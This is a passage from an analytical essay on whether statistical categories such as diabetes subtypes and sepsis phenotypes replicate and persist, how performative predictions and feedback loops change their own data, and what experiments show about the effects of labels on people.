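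Fixed centroids make sense for a clinic, which can't run a cluster analysis on one patient. The problem is counting the resulting labels as evidence that the groups exist. Every new cohort sorted this way adds a paper in which the four subtypes appear, and later researchers can cite it as a replication. They may then ask only what the subtypes predict or how common they are.

*Validation of a Diabetes Subtype Classification Model Using Data from U.S. Adults* measures how well a model identifies the existing subtypes, then reports that severe subtypes became more common among patients at an Alabama university after the pandemic. The later period had only 155 patients, who were about seven years younger on average than the earlier ones. The patients' health may have worsened, but a high accuracy score means only that the model reproduces the labels. A reader who sees a trend in severe subtypes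 has little reason to wonder whether the subtypes exist. When a label circulates without the doubts about it, it can begin to harden long before it affects anyone's treatment.

### The sepsis phenotypes

A replication of an American sepsis study grouped the same patients in two ways, first using the original study's centroids and then clustering afresh. In 2019 Seymour and colleagues had applied k-means to 29 routine measurements from 20,189 emergency patients and found four "phenotypes", alpha to delta. Deaths within 28 days ranged from 2% in alpha to 32% in delta, which raised hopes that doctors could match treatments to phenotypes.

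In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) followed the original method as closely as they could, using 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They ran a new k-means clustering at each site, with k set to four. They also assigned the same patients to the nearest American centroids, then compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index.

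The index looks at pairs of cases. Eight test scores make 28 pairs. If one grouping splits them between 4 and 5 and another between 3 and 4, the two agree on 21 pairs: 9 that both put together and 12 that both keep apart. That is 75% agreement, but groupings of these sizes would agree on about 50.5% of pairs by chance. The adjusted index is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

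(0.75 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.49

Moving one person out of eight therefore lowers the index from 1 to about 0.49. In a dataset of thousands, moving one person would hardly affect it.

For the sepsis patients, the index was 0.21 in Stockholm, 0.26 in Oxford and 0.27 in Oslo, so the American centroids and the local clusters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. When Yoon and colleagues sorted the Stockholm patients by four sets of centroids (Stockholm's own, Oxford's, Oslo's and the American ones), all four agreed on the group for only 41% of patients. Differences between American and European hospitals can't fully explain this. Stockholm's clusters matched Oxford's fairly well, with an index of 0.57, but matched Oslo's about as badly as they matched the American ones.

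Death rates still differed across the four groups in Stockholm, ranging from 5% to 33%. Researchers who had only assigned patients to the old centroids and compared death rates would probably have concluded that they had validated the phenotypes. But Yoon and colleagues point out that almost any division of patients by how ill they are should produce different death rates.

Their own study has limits. They tried only dividing patients into four clusters, so their results don't show whether three or six would have replicated better. Many variables lacked more than a fifth of their values, 13 of the 29 in the Stockholm data and 21 in the American data. Patients also reach hospital at different stages of the illness, so stable kinds of sepsis might exist that a single set of measurements near admission is too crude to reveal. *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* (Zhang,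 Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the patients moved to a different phenotype when researchers added information about the microbes involved.

### How sure is one person's label?

Even if a set of clusters replicated perfectly, some people would lie close to a boundary. Mori and colleagues describe two women with type 2 diabetes, both diagnosed at 58, with the same HbA1c and insulin estimates. One has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The Swedish centroids put the first in the age-related subtype and the second in the obesity-related one. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, that difference is about 1.4 kilograms, which she might gain in a short time.

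Every diagnosis with a cut-off has this problem. Diabetes is diagnosed at an HbA1c of 6.5%, so a person at 6.4% does not have it. But doctors know that cut-off and can compare the patient's number with it. A subtype depends on five measurements at once, so a doctor who sees only the label cannot easily tell that the patient was nearly assigned to a different one.

The doctor could see how close it was if the record also contained a measure of uncertainty. Mori, Zaharia and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, convert a patient's distances from the four centroids into percentages that add up to 100, with the nearest centroid getting the most. They then condense the percentages into a single number, the normalised relative entropy:

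1 + (sum of p × ln p) / ln 4

Here p is each percentage as a proportion. The result is 0 if all four subtypes get 25%, and 1 if one of them gets 100%. One patient assigned to the age-related subtype had 34% for that subtype and 26%, 24% and 16% for the others, which gives 0.02. Another patient with the same label had 97% for it and scored 0.87.

Among 859 recently diagnosed patients in Germany, the median percentage for the assigned subtype was 48.8%, so more than half got less than 50% for the subtype on their label. The percentages come from a formula applied to distances, and nobody knows the true subtypes against which to check them, so they don't show that half the labels are wrong. *Machine learning-based reproducible prediction of type 2 diabetes subtypes* uses another method, which puts patients in an "undecidable" cluster if no subtype reaches 60% in its model. Only 14.2% of participants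 ended up there.

Patients also move between groups over time. Watanabe-Shimoji, Tanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease*, clustered 3,952 Japanese patients twice, about five years apart. In the age-related subtype, 94.8% were still in the same group the second time. The figure was 74.1% for the insulin-deficient subtype and 69.7% for the obesity-related one, but only 31.4% for the severe insulin-resistant subtype. Most of those who left this subtype had moved to one of the two mild groups.

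Some of these patients had presumably become healthier or received better treatment. Weight loss alone can change a patient's subtype, because BMI is one of the variables. Measurement error will have moved other patients. And because the researchers ran the clustering again, the boundaries may have shifted, changing the subtype of some patients whose condition had stayed the same. For about two in three patients labeled with severe insulin-resistant diabetes at diagnosis, that label would no longer match the new clustering.

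### The case for the severe subtypes

The same Japanese study contains some of the best evidence in favour of the subtypes. The researchers used the elbow method to choose the number of clusters and got four. Patients who began in the severe insulin-resistant group later had the most serious kidney disease. Their risk of reaching stage 4, in which the kidneys have lost most of their function, was about twice that of the age-related group, even after adjustment for age, weight, HbA1c, blood pressure, smoking and existing kidney function. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1). The researchers also did not adjust for the insulin-resistance score itself, so the extra risk may come from the degree of insulin resistance rather than from a separate kind of diabetes.

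Severe subtypes also recur elsewhere. In *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes*, Khamis, Abdul and colleagues (2025) sorted 586 patients in Dubai in two ways, by clustering them directly and by using models trained on an earlier group's clusters. Agreement between the two methods, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was above 0.90 for the two severe subtypes and between 0.42 and 0.63 for the age-related subtype. It was sometimes below zero for a fifth subtype, mild early-onset diabetes, which the same researchers had proposed earlier. About 43% of patients belonged to more than one cluster.

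Genetic studies also support the existence of the groups. The insulin-resistant subtype, unlike the others, is not associated with genetic scores for poor insulin secretion, which is hard to explain if the four groups are only arbitrary divisions of one disease. Ahlqvist and her colleagues also object to the idea that they simply ran a program on the data, since they chose variables that reflect the main ways diabetes develops.

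Patient outcomes in each group vary more than the labels suggest. In a long Swedish follow-up, patients with the insulin-resistant subtype had a high risk of death, whereas *Insulin-deficient diabetes subtype is linked to higher rates of kidney disease* reports a high risk of death in the insulin-deficient subtype in Chile. Among 541 Ghanaians in *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, 73% fell into the obesity-related group, and the insulin-resistant group had no dominant pattern of complications.

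Both sides can be largely right. The severe subtypes consist of people at the extremes of the data, with very little insulin or very strong resistance to it. Such people exist in most populations and tend to develop particular complications, so a cluster analysis will usually find them again, but this does not show that a gap separates them from everyone else. The mild subtypes lie closer together, and the boundary between them moves most from one study to the next.

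If there is no gap between the groups, the original measurements should predict more than the labels, and in several comparisons they do. Mori and colleagues' 2026 review describes a reanalysis of a drug trial in which the subtypes explained 20% of the variation in patients' response to sulfonylureas, a common type of diabetes drug. A model that used the patients' measurements instead explained 33%. Age at diagnosis alone was as good as the subtypes at predicting how fast blood sugar would worsen.

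Only one trial seems to have been designed to test whether the subtypes need different treatment. It compared two newer types of drug in 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients, and the same type lowered blood sugar more in both groups. Supporters can reply that the trial lasted only six months, excluded people with more advanced disease, and measured blood sugar rather than the heart and kidney benefits they expect. They also argue that a doctor can remember four subtypes more easily than a separate prediction model for each complication.

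The sepsis phenotypes have supporters for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite reanalyses in which some treatments helped or harmed patients with certain phenotypes more than others. Their most persuasive example uses a different classification, which identifies patients with an overactive or an exhausted immune system from two blood markers. In a randomised trial, patients who received a drug matched to their immune state had better organ function. A similar trial would strengthen the case for the sepsis phenotypes far more than finding all four phenotypes in another cohort.

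### Stable groups and binding groups

*A web-based application for diabetes subtyping* (Mori, Prystupa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tool that the German Diabetes Center launched in May 2023 and that anyone can use. A user enters the patient's sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and blood results, and the program assigns the patient to the subtype with the nearest Swedish centroid. It also shows how similar the patient is to each subtype on a bar, so a doctor can at least recognise a borderline case.

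The developers of the diabetes subtypes say that treatment guidelines do not yet recommend using them. The 2026 review describes current guidelines as mostly one-size-fits-all. A 2023 international consensus report called for researchers to publish a measure of uncertainty with every subtype, and favored individual prediction models for choosing treatments. It described the use of precision medicine in diabetes care as "largely aspirational". Another obstacle is that the insulin estimates require a fasting blood test that most clinics don't routinely do.

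The subtypes have spread among researchers but have apparently changed few patients' care. By the test for binding categories, people rely on them to some extent, but they have hardly any consequences. In contrast, hospitals' income depended on the hospital payment groups from the first year, even though patients' costs varied widely within each group.

Replication measures whether a group is stable, so it is a useful check among several in an audit. It doesn't show whether the group binds people, since either can be true without the other. Evidence of binding has to come from budgets, forms and contracts. After a failed replication, though, it is possible to see whether a category persists anyway. For the sepsis phenotypes, that test began in June 2026. If hospitals or drug trials still sort patients by the American centroids in five years, with no better evidence than they have now, the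 phenotypes will have begun to persist for reasons other than the data.

The diabetes subtypes could become binding much faster if a health service decided to pay for an expensive kidney drug only for patients with severe insulin-resistant diabetes. That decision would not change the replication evidence. If the pattern seen in Japanese patients held, about two thirds of those who qualified at diagnosis would no longer qualify five years later, and whether a patient got the drug could depend on which year's blood test her doctor entered.

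## Formal models of predictions that change their own data

If a health service paid for a kidney drug only for patients with severe insulin-resistant diabetes, those patients would probably have less kidney disease afterwards. Researchers who studied them later might conclude that the subtype had never predicted kidney disease very well, when in fact doctors had prevented some of the disease by acting on the prediction. Standard machine learning assumes that predictions don't change people's data, just as a forecast doesn't change the weather.

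*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped this assumption. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that the model is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction.

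### Stable models and optimal models

In this framework, θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people generate once an institution uses the model with those settings. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases used to test them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the current one produces. An analyst who retrains a stable model on fresh data therefore gets the same model.

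Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to an invented example with two groups of job seekers. If employers saw no forecasts, 70% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group would find work. When employers do see them, each percentage point that a group's forecast is above 50% raises the share who find work by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. A model that forecasts 70% and 30% therefore leads to outcomes of 74% and 26%. Retraining on those outcomes gives forecasts of 74% and 26%, which lead to outcomes of 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the process settles at 75% and 25%, where forecasts and outcomes match.

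The optimal model makes more extreme forecasts than the stable model, about 83% and 17%, and the outcomes are about 77% and 23%. Although its forecasts are more extreme than the outcomes, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because it pushes the outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the weak group is worse off under the optimal model than under the stable one.

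Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people's data respond only mildly to changes in the model, and if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough for the best model to stand out clearly. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how strongly the loss curves, and β how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining then closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap to the stable model, which is four fifths for the job seekers. If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

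*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the curvature requirement. It extends the guarantees to common losses that the 2020 theorem did not fully cover, and to cases where several models act on the same people or a population's response depends on its past.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Bands and cut-offs easily violate the requirement that the response be mild, because lowering a forecast from 26% to 24% can greatly change the help an office gives a person. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each have a 30% chance of finding work with counselling and a 20% chance without it, and the office counsels only people with a forecast of at least 25%. If the model forecasts 30% for everyone, they all get counselling, 300 find work, and the forecast is right. If it forecasts 20%, nobody gets counselling, 200 find work, and the forecast is also right.

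Both models are stable, so which one the office ends up with depends on where it starts. If its first model mistakenly forecasts 24%, counselling stops, 200 people find work, and retraining lowers the forecast to 20%, where it stays. The new data contain nobody who received counselling, so the office has no evidence that it would have helped.

Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk would not solve the problem. The average squared error is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.21 for the 30% one, since a rarer outcome is easier to predict, so the optimal model is the one under which 100 fewer people find work. A stable model can also be bad by the framework's own standard, as Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining may lead to one that is far from optimal or even maximises performative risk.

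*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) models people who decide whether to comply with a burdensome rule, knowing how a classifier will reward them. The classifier sees only a noisy signal of what they did. In Penn's numerical example, the best classifier of the usual kind rewards people whose signals suggest compliance. About 81% comply, and it classifies 78.7% of people correctly. Another classifier rewards the people who seem least likely to have complied. Only 13% then comply, but it classifies 80.1% correctly, because people are easier to classify when nearly all of them behave alike. An office that tuned its system only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to prefer the second classifier, though no office would openly adopt such a rule.

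### When only the records change

A category can also look correct without anyone in it behaving differently. Suppose a benefits office has sorted its claimants into clusters A and B, with 1,000 people in each, and 10% of each cluster break the rules. Inspectors check 800 people in A and 200 in B, chosen at random within each cluster, and record 80 violations in A and 20 in B. As a share of all claimants, A appears to have four times as many violations as B (8% against 2%), although inspectors found violations in 10% of their checks in both clusters.

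Dividing violations by inspections corrects the comparison only if the office recorded the inspections that found nothing and chose people at random. If inspectors had instead picked the 200 people in B after tip-offs and found 60 violations, B's rate per inspection would be 30%, and B would wrongly look worse than A.

If the office divides next year's 1,000 inspections in proportion to recorded violations, A gets 800 and B gets 200 again. The new records will look much like the old ones, and staff may take this as confirmation.

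*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the number of balls at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

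When the rates are 10% and 11%, almost all patrols eventually go to the second neighbourhood, although it has only about 52% of the crime. Reports from residents reduce this effect because they reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second neighbourhood about 54% of patrols if reports and police discoveries count equally, but 91% if reports have a weight of only 1%. So a moderate amount of independent information can remove most of the distortion. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which may not be true where they distrust the police.

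*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from predictions that change only how people measure it. In its example, police captains receive crime forecasts that a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work. Another captain rotates the officers who patrol the hotspots without adding patrols, and notices after a month that the forecasts are useless.

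The first captain may come to trust the software more, even if nobody retrains it. The paper calls this a credibility feedback loop. Each apparent success gives staff another reason to rely on the software, which could help to entrench a category.

### When the outcome itself changes

In other cases the records are accurate, but the institution has made the prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. Because of the side effects, the hospital wants to treat fewer of these patients, and it decides to keep treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital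 has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

An invented example shows how the new policy affects the model's apparent accuracy. In it, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, because radiotherapy does nothing for those tumours. Only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, because they no longer get radiotherapy.

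The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the hospital in this example adopts the model, twenty more people die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart.

A rising AUC can be a good sign. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped the patients now selected for it, their survival would improve and the AUC would rise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, interpreting the change requires knowing whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

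Calibration is a different check. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example only 20% do, so this check would at least reveal a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the same patients get treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on the patients whose treatment decision changed. Poor calibration after adoption may therefore mean that a model has helped or harmed patients.

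Retraining would remove even this clue. The new model would forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. The model would be stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, and a new doctor could easily mistake the 20% for a fact about the disease.

The proofs cover a model with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC increased, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

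*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a prediction could change its own data in the case of ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improved enough to save more of them, the hospital might not find out, since it would have stopped using ECMO on these patients.

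*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This is sensible where doctors still treat some patients despite a poor forecast, but if every doctor follows the model, no unaffected cases are left to learn from.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can also fail because people act on it to prevent the outcome. Suppose a hospital model identifies 100 patients at high risk of returning soon after discharge and 100 at low risk. Without any follow-up, 30 of the first group and 10 of the second would return. Nurses call the high-risk patients, and only 10 of them return, the same number as in the low-risk group. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, so it now seems no better than guessing, although the calls it prompted prevented 20 returns. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial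 self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might abandon a useful policy because of the drop in AUC.

Retraining could be just as damaging. The new model would put both groups at 10%, the nurses would stop calling, and 30 high-risk patients would again return. The next model would restore the warning. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the best forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists there, because people respond to any forecast in a way that makes it wrong.

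With frequent retraining, a category that brings people effective help may therefore fade from the data, while one that takes help away may become more distinct.

Inspections can also change people's behavior while the records remain misleading. Suppose frequent inspections deter people in cluster A, and their true violation rate falls from 10% to 5%. The 800 inspections in A now find 40 violations, and the 200 in cluster B still find 20. A has twice as many recorded violations per head as B, so the records still seem to justify the suspicion, although A's members now break the rules half as often as B's.

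### Where a decision can feed back

Distinguishing changed records from changed outcomes is enough for simple cases, but a real decision can affect a model in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides these into five types, all of which can occur in bank lending.

| Feedback loop | What the bank's decision changes |
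|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies, since people from groups that the bank often refuses may give up |
| Individual | The borrower's real ability to repay |
| Feature | The borrower's recorded characteristics, such as a credit score |
| Model | The data for retraining, since the bank sees repayments only from people it lent to |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays, which a higher interest rate makes less likely |

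Feature and model loops can operate when only the records change, as in the inspection example. The radiotherapy case would become an outcome loop if the hospital retrained its model. In a sampling loop, people disappear from the data. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform where users left if it did not recommend them a certain item, and new users tended to come from whichever group was larger. One group, which was less interested in the item on average, shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

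Feedback can also correct a mistake. In another of their simulations, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest in the item. As it recorded what users actually clicked on, the error gradually disappeared. Unlike the police urn, the platform kept getting accurate information about the people it had misjudged.

Pagan and colleagues call a feedback loop "adversarial" when people deliberately respond to get a better decision. A student may study harder and become better qualified for college, or practise only for the entrance test. These loops are the closest that the formal work comes to Hacking's looping effect, but they leave out the change in how Hacking's patients thought of themselves.

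### What the models leave out

Most of these results assume that people always respond to a given model in the same way, so using it twice produces the same data. People who have learned to distrust an office may respond differently the second time, and some newer models do allow for memory. The institution also rarely knows how people will respond. Fybish and Susnjak describe this as one of the main obstacles to finding an optimal model, and many of the methods they review try to estimate the response. Penn avoids the problem by assuming that the designer already knows it.

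*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework, by Perdomo and colleagues, also has no baseline for what happens when nobody uses a model. The framework can compare one model in use with another, but it cannot define the effect of introducing a model where none was in use. That effect is often the one that matters most when a category may have created the difference it describes.

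The categories usually stay fixed too. Retraining can change a borrower's risk of default, but "default" means the same thing throughout. When an insurer repeats a cluster analysis, it may get five groups instead of four, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, are still the "low engagers". The mathematics of retraining doesn't cover that decision. It also doesn't represent a category's name separately from the category, although a nurse may treat a "low engager" differently from a member of "cluster 3".

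The formal models also mostly leave out the reuse of labels by other institutions. Fybish and Susnjak review work on several models that act on the same population, such as those of competing universities or banks, but each institution in that work generally has its own model. The clinics that copied the insurer's label are a different problem, because improving the insurer's model would not help their patients.

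Researchers also usually assume the strength of the response. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data, but they made up the rule for how applicants would react to the model. Measuring how much a label changes people's lives takes experiments, or comparisons of people just above and below a cut-off.

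## Experiments and cut-off studies on the effect of labels

People whom an institution labels "high risk" usually fare worse than people it labels "low risk", but this is weak evidence that the label harms them, because the two groups differed before anyone labeled them. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning labels at random. Cut-off studies avoid it by comparing people whose scores were almost the same but who fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

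### Adverts that imply a type

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies that tested whether people start to see themselves as they think an advertiser sees them. For example, a woman who sees an advert for hiking boots, and knows that the advertiser chose her because of her browsing history, can infer that someone thinks she is outdoorsy.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes, then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students that the advert was a response to their browsing, told others that it reflected details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students who thought the advert reflected their browsing were more likely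 than the others to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. Mentioning age and gender made no difference to students' interest in the coupon.

Everyone saw the same advert, so its content can't explain the difference. The students apparently responded to the idea that somebody had studied their behavior and drawn a conclusion about them, as companies do when they sort customers into segments. In another study, people who thought their browsing had prompted an advert for an environmental product saw themselves as greener. *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too*, the researchers' account in The Conversation, reports that these people also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity, so the effect reached beyond the product.

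The label had an effect only if it was believable. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Advertisers can perhaps strengthen an identity that someone already partly has, but they can hardly create one from nothing. People also have to know why they are seeing an advert for the label to affect them. Advertisers mark targeted adverts with a small blue triangle, but surveys suggest that few people know what it means.

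The researchers largely measured how people saw themselves and what they intended to buy after a single advert, which does not show a lasting change. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, a thesis from the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested less flattering adverts, such as those for weight-loss products and wrinkle creams. It reports some support for a temporary shift in how people saw themselves, but no evidence for its proposed explanation, that the shift came from feeling publicly exposed. The experiment split 120 people across five conditions, about 24 in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

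### False results from a genetic test

People find a genetic test result harder to dismiss than an advert. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2018) tested people's genes, then randomly assigned them to be told that they had either a high-risk or a protective result for obesity. In one experiment, 116 people exercised after hearing their supposed result. In another, 107 people ate, and the researchers measured how full they became.

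The false results affected people's endurance, the performance of their heart and lungs, and their fullness after eating, each time in the direction the result predicted. In some cases, believing one had a genetic risk made more difference than actually having it. Physical measurements are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but someone who expects to run badly may try less hard, which also changes their breathing.

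The closest recent test, *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), found much less. The researchers took fake DNA samples from 76 healthy young adults, then told one group that their genes made them highly sensitive to stress, another that they had low sensitivity, and a further group that they had low sensitivity but a high risk of diabetes. This last group allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the stress label from the effect of bad news in general. All participants then gave a mock job-interview speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive judges in lab coats.

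People with the high-stress label were more worried about their result and felt more restless, both before and after the ordeal. The people who expected diabetes did not react this way. But the high-stress label had no significant effect on stress hormones, heart rate, blood pressure or memory. The experiment had about 25 people in each group and was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it may have missed small ones. It also tested a different trait from the obesity experiments, so it is not a direct replication. Vogel and colleagues cite other evidence that labels affect performance, in which people who knew they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests than carriers who did not know.

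Studies of genuine risk estimates have generally looked for the opposite effect, in which people who learn of a high risk exercise more and so make the prediction less likely to come true. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* combines six studies with 1,704 participants and finds no effect on physical activity (standardised difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.07). Five of the six studies relied on self-reported exercise.

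*Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* describes a trial in which researchers in Cambridgeshire gave 569 healthy middle-aged adults lifestyle advice, either alone or with an estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes, and measured their activity objectively. After eight weeks, those who had received a genetic estimate were no more active than those who had received only advice, within a fairly narrow margin of error. There was also no sign that the estimates discouraged people. A label may affect someone on a treadmill minutes after they hear it but make little difference to their activity over the next two months.

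### A wrong prediction in an investment game

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) took their label from a working machine-learning model. They recruited 566 people online, asked about their personal traits, and had them play the borrower in a simple game. An investor has 10 units of money and can keep or hand over all of it. If the investor hands it over, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. The model used each borrower's answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units.

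Borrowers who heard no prediction returned an average of 12.15 units. Those told that the model predicted they would return more than 10, and that the investor had known this, returned 13.45. Those told that the model predicted they would be selfish, and that the investor had trusted them anyway, returned 9.13. When the investor had not seen the prediction of selfishness, borrowers returned 10.45.

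The prediction alone seems to have lowered repayments, and the investor's knowledge of it seems to have lowered them further. Bauer and Gill suggest that the prediction gave borrowers a reference point, and that the investor's decision to ignore it gave them an excuse, because a borrower could tell herself that someone who invests despite a warning must not expect much back. Borrowers in this situation guessed that the investor expected 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction.

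Wrong predictions accounted for nearly all of the effect, and correct ones made no significant difference. Bauer and Gill used a separate question to estimate how generous each borrower usually was. Generous borrowers returned 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when wrongly labeled selfish. Selfish borrowers returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 when wrongly labeled generous.

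This looks like the reverse of the advertising result, where a label worked only if it fitted the person. Both results make sense if labels most affect people who find them believable but do not yet behave accordingly. The borrowers had filled in a questionnaire without knowing its purpose, so they had little reason to reject either prediction. In the advertising study, people with no interest in the outdoors had an obvious reason to reject the label.

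The model's accuracy was also 19.4% higher when borrowers knew the prediction and knew that the investor had seen it. An analyst who looked only at the repayments might conclude that the model predicted borrowers' behavior well, when its predictions had partly influenced borrowers to behave as predicted.

Some borrowers heard that the prediction came from human experts instead of the model, and this mostly made no difference. The exception was when the investor had seen a prediction that the borrower would be selfish and invested anyway. Borrowers then returned 12.03 units if the prediction came from experts, compared with 9.13 if it came from the model. They believed that investors trusted experts more than machines, so they saw investing against the experts' advice as a real kindness that deserved a reward. But investors actually expected experts and the model to be about equally accurate.

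The experiment measured these responses artificially, by asking each borrower what she would return under both predictions before she learned which one the model had made. This may have encouraged her to give contrasting answers. The estimate of people's usual generosity was also rough. Among borrowers who heard no prediction, it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63.4% of the time. The game took place once, between strangers, and even the largest average change was worth only about 42 cents. A borrower with a bank account and a reputation to protect might behave differently.

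The most striking result also depends on investors ignoring predictions of selfishness, which they did in only 15.4% of cases in a pilot study. After such a prediction, the borrower usually received no money and so had no chance to prove the model wrong.

### How to compare people at a cut-off

Because researchers cannot randomly assign real exam results to schoolchildren, they can use a regression discontinuity study to estimate the effect of passing, comparing students just below the pass mark with those at or just above it. If the pass mark is 60, a student with 59 marks and a student with 60 are likely to be very similar, even though only the student with 60 has passed.

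Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60, and the share of students who later go to college rises with their marks like this:

| Mark | Label | Share who go to college |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Fail | 47% |
| 58 | Fail | 48% |
| 59 | Fail | 49% |
| 60 | Pass | 55% |
| 61 | Pass | 56% |
| 62 | Pass | 57% |

Of the students who passed, 56% went to college, compared with 48% of those who failed. But college-going rises by one percentage point with each additional mark, whether or not students pass. Extending the trend among students who failed gives an expected rate of 50% at the passing mark of 60, where the actual rate is 55%. The label therefore accounts for 5 points of the 8-point gap, and the difference in marks accounts for the other 3.

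This reasoning fails if teachers raise favourite students' scores to get them above the cut-off. Researchers therefore check whether unusually many students fall just above it, and whether characteristics such as race or family income change suddenly there. They also have to choose how far from the cut-off to look. Students within a narrow range are more similar, but there are few of them, while a wide range makes the result depend more on having the right trend line. A result that appears only with some ranges deserves little trust.

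Even a good cut-off study applies only to people near the cut-off, and it measures the effect of everything that changes there. If students who fail must attend a summer class, the jump in outcomes at the cut-off combines the effect of the class with the effect of the word "fail". Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, warn other economists that studies using test cut-offs to evaluate a class may partly be measuring the effect of the label.

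### Test labels and going to college

Papay, Murnane and Willett studied labels that had no official consequences. Massachusetts gives students a score on its mathematics tests along with a label, such as "Needs Improvement", "Proficient" or "Advanced". Among low-income students in urban schools who scored near the top cut-off in tenth grade, being labelled "Advanced" instead of "Proficient" raised the share who went to college by five percentage points. The increase was ten points among students who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college.

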